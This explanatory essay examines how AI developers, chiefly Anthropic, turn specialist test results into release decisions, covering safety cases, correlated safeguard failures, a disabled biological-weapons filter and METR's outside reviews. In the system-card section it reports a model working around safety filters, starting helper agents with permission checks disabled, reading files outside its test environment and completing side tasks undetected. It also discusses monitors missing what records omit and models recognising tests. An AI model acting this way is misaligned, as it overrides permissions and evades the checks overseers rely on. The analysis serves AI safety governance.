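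*Notes on Patterns and Problems in Emerging Multiagent* observes that similar agents tend to act alike, so AI overseers that run on the same model as the agents they watch may share those agents' faults. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recommends monitors from a different model family. Anderson also notes that developers' published safety evaluations rarely test groups of agents, although a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has.

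Even a varied group of monitors can't find what is missing from the records they read. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. If a system that has kept to its goal and one that has drifted from it leave identical records, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same verdict. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Overseers who read only the news team's documentation would be in this position, because the documentation could include a promise to limit misinformation whether or not the code did so. They would also have to read the code or run the program on articles that someone else had already checked.

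## How AI developers turn specialist findings into one decision

Before releasing a model, a developer must turn findings from biologists, security experts, alignment auditors and outside testers into one decision. Much of what the public knows about this process comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos gives approved users more freedom in fields such as biology.

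### From test results to a level of risk

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outsiders for some. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of them.

| Area | Who tested | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic staff, outside experts and several companies | May help people with basic training make known weapons, but can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones |
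| Hacking | Anthropic, with outsiders testing the safeguards | The most capable model it had released |
| Alignment | Anthropic, using automated audits and monitoring of internal use, and outside partners | Low risk of catastrophe (previously "very low") |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic and METR | Low risk |

The biology and chemistry experts who tested the model passed on ratings as well as written observations. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Anthropic published the individual ratings in a chart, so readers can see a disagreement that an average would hide.

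In another exercise, teams of biologists and language-model experts had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plant specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists. But the plant specialists noticed a trade-off the model had not pointed out, between resistance genes that acted on connected pathways. Someone who saw only the grades would have learned little about this weakness in the model.

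The automated biology tests gave mixed results. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a test of designing DNA to evade safety screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model might have reached the lower of its two danger thresholds for biology and chemistry, and applied the safeguards for that threshold.

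The alignment findings also came from several sources. The automated audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour than in Claude Opus 5. Monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or started helper agents with permission checks disabled, apparently to finish a user's task. An outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment. In separate tests, it was among the best models Anthropic had tried at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected.

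The last finding affects how much the others can show. Monitoring found no long-running deception, but this is less reassuring if the model is good at hiding things. Anthropic itself calls the last finding weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It nevertheless judged the risk to be no higher than in its August assessment. That assessment had already raised the risk from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain.

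Someone at Anthropic evidently considered these findings together, but Anthropic doesn't name a person or team in the card's description of the risk assessment process. It writes that "we" make the final determination, using the finished model's capabilities and the trends during training, and that outside testers contribute to "our launch decision-making". One person may have read all the evidence, or a committee may have combined the conclusions of separate teams.

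### Who makes the decision

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Later revisions gave outsiders a larger role. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to govern the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This authority does not by itself let the trust stop a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has sections on both outside review and governance.

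Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff has a role close to an integrator's. It reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The company's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. But weighing all the evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. That same month, OpenAI launched the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

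OpenAI also gives readers less evidence to check. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz called that model's system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. A longer card makes it easier to question a conclusion, but readers are also more likely to miss something important in it.

### Safety cases and shared weaknesses

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses this structure to assess misalignment risk. The report covers all the company's models, whereas a system card explains how one new model changes the overall risk assessment.

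Claim 3 of the argument's eight main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The headings of Claim 3's four sub-claims are more cautiously worded.

| Evidence | How likely is undetected, pervasive misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
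| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| Overall | Very unlikely |

Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they are at least partly independent. But if models behave well because they recognise tests, assessments of both earlier and current models could be wrong for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A specialist assigned to one sub-claim could judge the evidence for it correctly without knowing how much that evidence overlaps with the rest.

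The effect of such overlaps is easier to calculate for safeguards. Suppose a dangerous request causes harm only if the model complies, a filter fails to block the reply and a monitor fails to alert staff, and suppose each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they miss requests independently, 0.1% get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 10% if they all miss the same requests.

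Many cases fall in between. For example, all three safeguards might fail when a request is in an obscure language. The table is based on the assumption that some share of dangerous requests exploits a common weakness like this, and that the safeguards fail independently on the rest.

| Requests exploiting a shared weakness | Missed by each safeguard | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
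| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If three specialists each tested one safeguard, they could all report a 10% failure rate whether or not the safeguards shared a weakness. Yet a shared weakness that affects only 1% of requests makes it about eleven times as likely that all three will fail together. The developer could detect the difference by sending 1,000 dangerous requests through all three safeguards. About one would get through if the safeguards were independent, and about 50 if 5% of requests exploited a shared weakness. This works only if the test includes requests that exploit the weakness. Real attackers may also repeat whatever succeeds, so they could get through far more often than the test suggests.

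Splitting an argument into claims can also make it harder to update. Claim 1 in the August report is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models. This weakens Claim 1. Such a model may also be better at concealing its aims in the alignment assessment behind Claim 3 and at evading the monitoring that is supposed to limit harm under Claim 5. A team that revised only Claim 1 would underestimate the effect on the whole argument.

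The September card has a section that updates both the individual claims and the overall assessment, where Anthropic can consider such effects. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card for the next version, released in November, again presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment. This approach avoids a lot of repetition, but a change in one part of a system can make an unchanged part dangerous, as new software did with a sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX. Anthropic's periodic risk reports provide some protection because they re-examine all its models and safeguards.

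### Eleven months without a filter

A safety case can also fail because a safeguard that works in tests isn't running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an example that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. For 11 months, the filters against biological weapons were off in 133 million exchanges between contractors and Anthropic's models, or about 400,000 a day.

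According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed earlier that a filter was off, and the disclosure led it to worsen its previous rating for known chemical and biological weapons. That doesn't establish that divided review was the cause, because a single reviewer responsible for the whole system could also have missed the problem.

But the gap does show how a safety argument can depend on a fact that no test of the model or the filter would reveal. Biologists can correctly measure how much help a model gives, and security testers can confirm that a filter stops most attacks, but someone still has to check that the filter is running everywhere people use the model. Some of Anthropic's other protections would not make up for a missing filter. For example, it pays people to find ways past its filters, but that does not protect a route that has no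 filter.

A simple end-to-end test would be to send a harmless message through every route each day, written so that the filter should block it. Any unblocked reply would reveal the gap. The test would need a complete list of routes, including those that only contractors use.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, assuming it had not left out something worse. Voluntary disclosure lets outsiders learn from a mistake, but only after the company has found it.

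### Examining the decision-maker's understanding

Even if specialists build a sound safety case, the person who approves the release may not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers should have to show that they understand the safety case. Writing a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because teams are under pressure to work faster and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody fully understands.

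One proposal would add two parts to a safety case. One is an Understanding Basis, which justifies treating the available understanding as sufficient. The people who write it check that the argument is logically sound and rests on facts. They compare the argument with outside sources and explain any surprising disagreement. They also identify simplifications and check whether each is "true enough" for the decision. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such useful simplifications felicitous falsehoods.

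Treating the three safeguards as independent would be one such simplification. The estimate of 0.1% would hardly change if only one dangerous request in 100,000 exploited a weakness they share, but it would be far too low if one in 100 did. A decision-maker who is told only the 0.1% figure can't tell which situation applies.

The other addition is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. It covers four subjects:

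- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the argument that it is safe
- the decision itself
- the reasons for framing the decision in that way

For each of the four subjects, the decision-maker must be able to explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise their view, which makes 20 abilities to assess. On the subject of the three safeguards, an examiner might ask a chief executive to predict how the risk would change if all three had been trained on the same examples. Someone who had only memorised the safety case would probably struggle to answer.

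Decision-makers also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues suggest treating unease, like that of the GPT-4o testers, as a reason to look for flaws.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two cases. The first was an invented robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people, given the danger that the agent might secretly pursue its own goals. The second was the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barrett and colleagues found that the method led them to change the system, the decision and the safety argument as well as document them.

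They also devised tests for the personal statements, but nobody took them. The trials therefore show that people can write the documents, but they don't show whether the documents improve decisions. A company under time pressure could have an AI system draft the personal statements too, so the tests would matter more than the statements themselves.

The method can't make one person understand everything. Barrett and colleagues expect that for the most critical decisions, understanding will be distributed across people and documents, so their personal statement allows for justified reliance on others as well as direct understanding. For example, a chief executive might reasonably trust a biologist's measurement but would still need to know which parts of the safety argument depend on it.

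### What outside reviewers could see

Outside reviewers can look for dependencies that a developer's teams have missed, if they have access to enough evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and in May it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR later updated its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

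In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions. Reviewers with this kind of access can find a faulty step in an argument, but they will have difficulty noticing an observation missing from the report.

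METR had much more access for its November reviews of AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, although it used Anthropic's models for free.

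Based on this evidence, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in July was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Unlike Anthropic, METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about how to describe a number close to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.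 "Less than two" is accurate, but METR preferred "roughly two", which makes it clear that the threshold is close.

The data did not establish whether the pace of progress had at least doubled. In its separate assessment of progress up to October, METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. The cause matters too, because only acceleration due to AI counts under Anthropic's September card. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8.

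Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Readers cannot tell from a yes-or-no verdict how much of this disagreement comes from the evidence and how much from the definition of the threshold.

Readers can't check most of that evidence. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason if faster progress elsewhere would also be dangerous, although secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial position too.

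METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than an unexplained verdict because readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't reinterpret data they haven't seen. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

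METR reviewed misalignment and automated research at Anthropic separately, although the two risks are connected. Anthropic's misalignment argument concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and Claude will probably fit that description more closely as it does more of the company's research. The October reviewers had to judge the misalignment argument from the written report alone, while the November team, which reviewed automated research, could study internal data on how Anthropic used AI.
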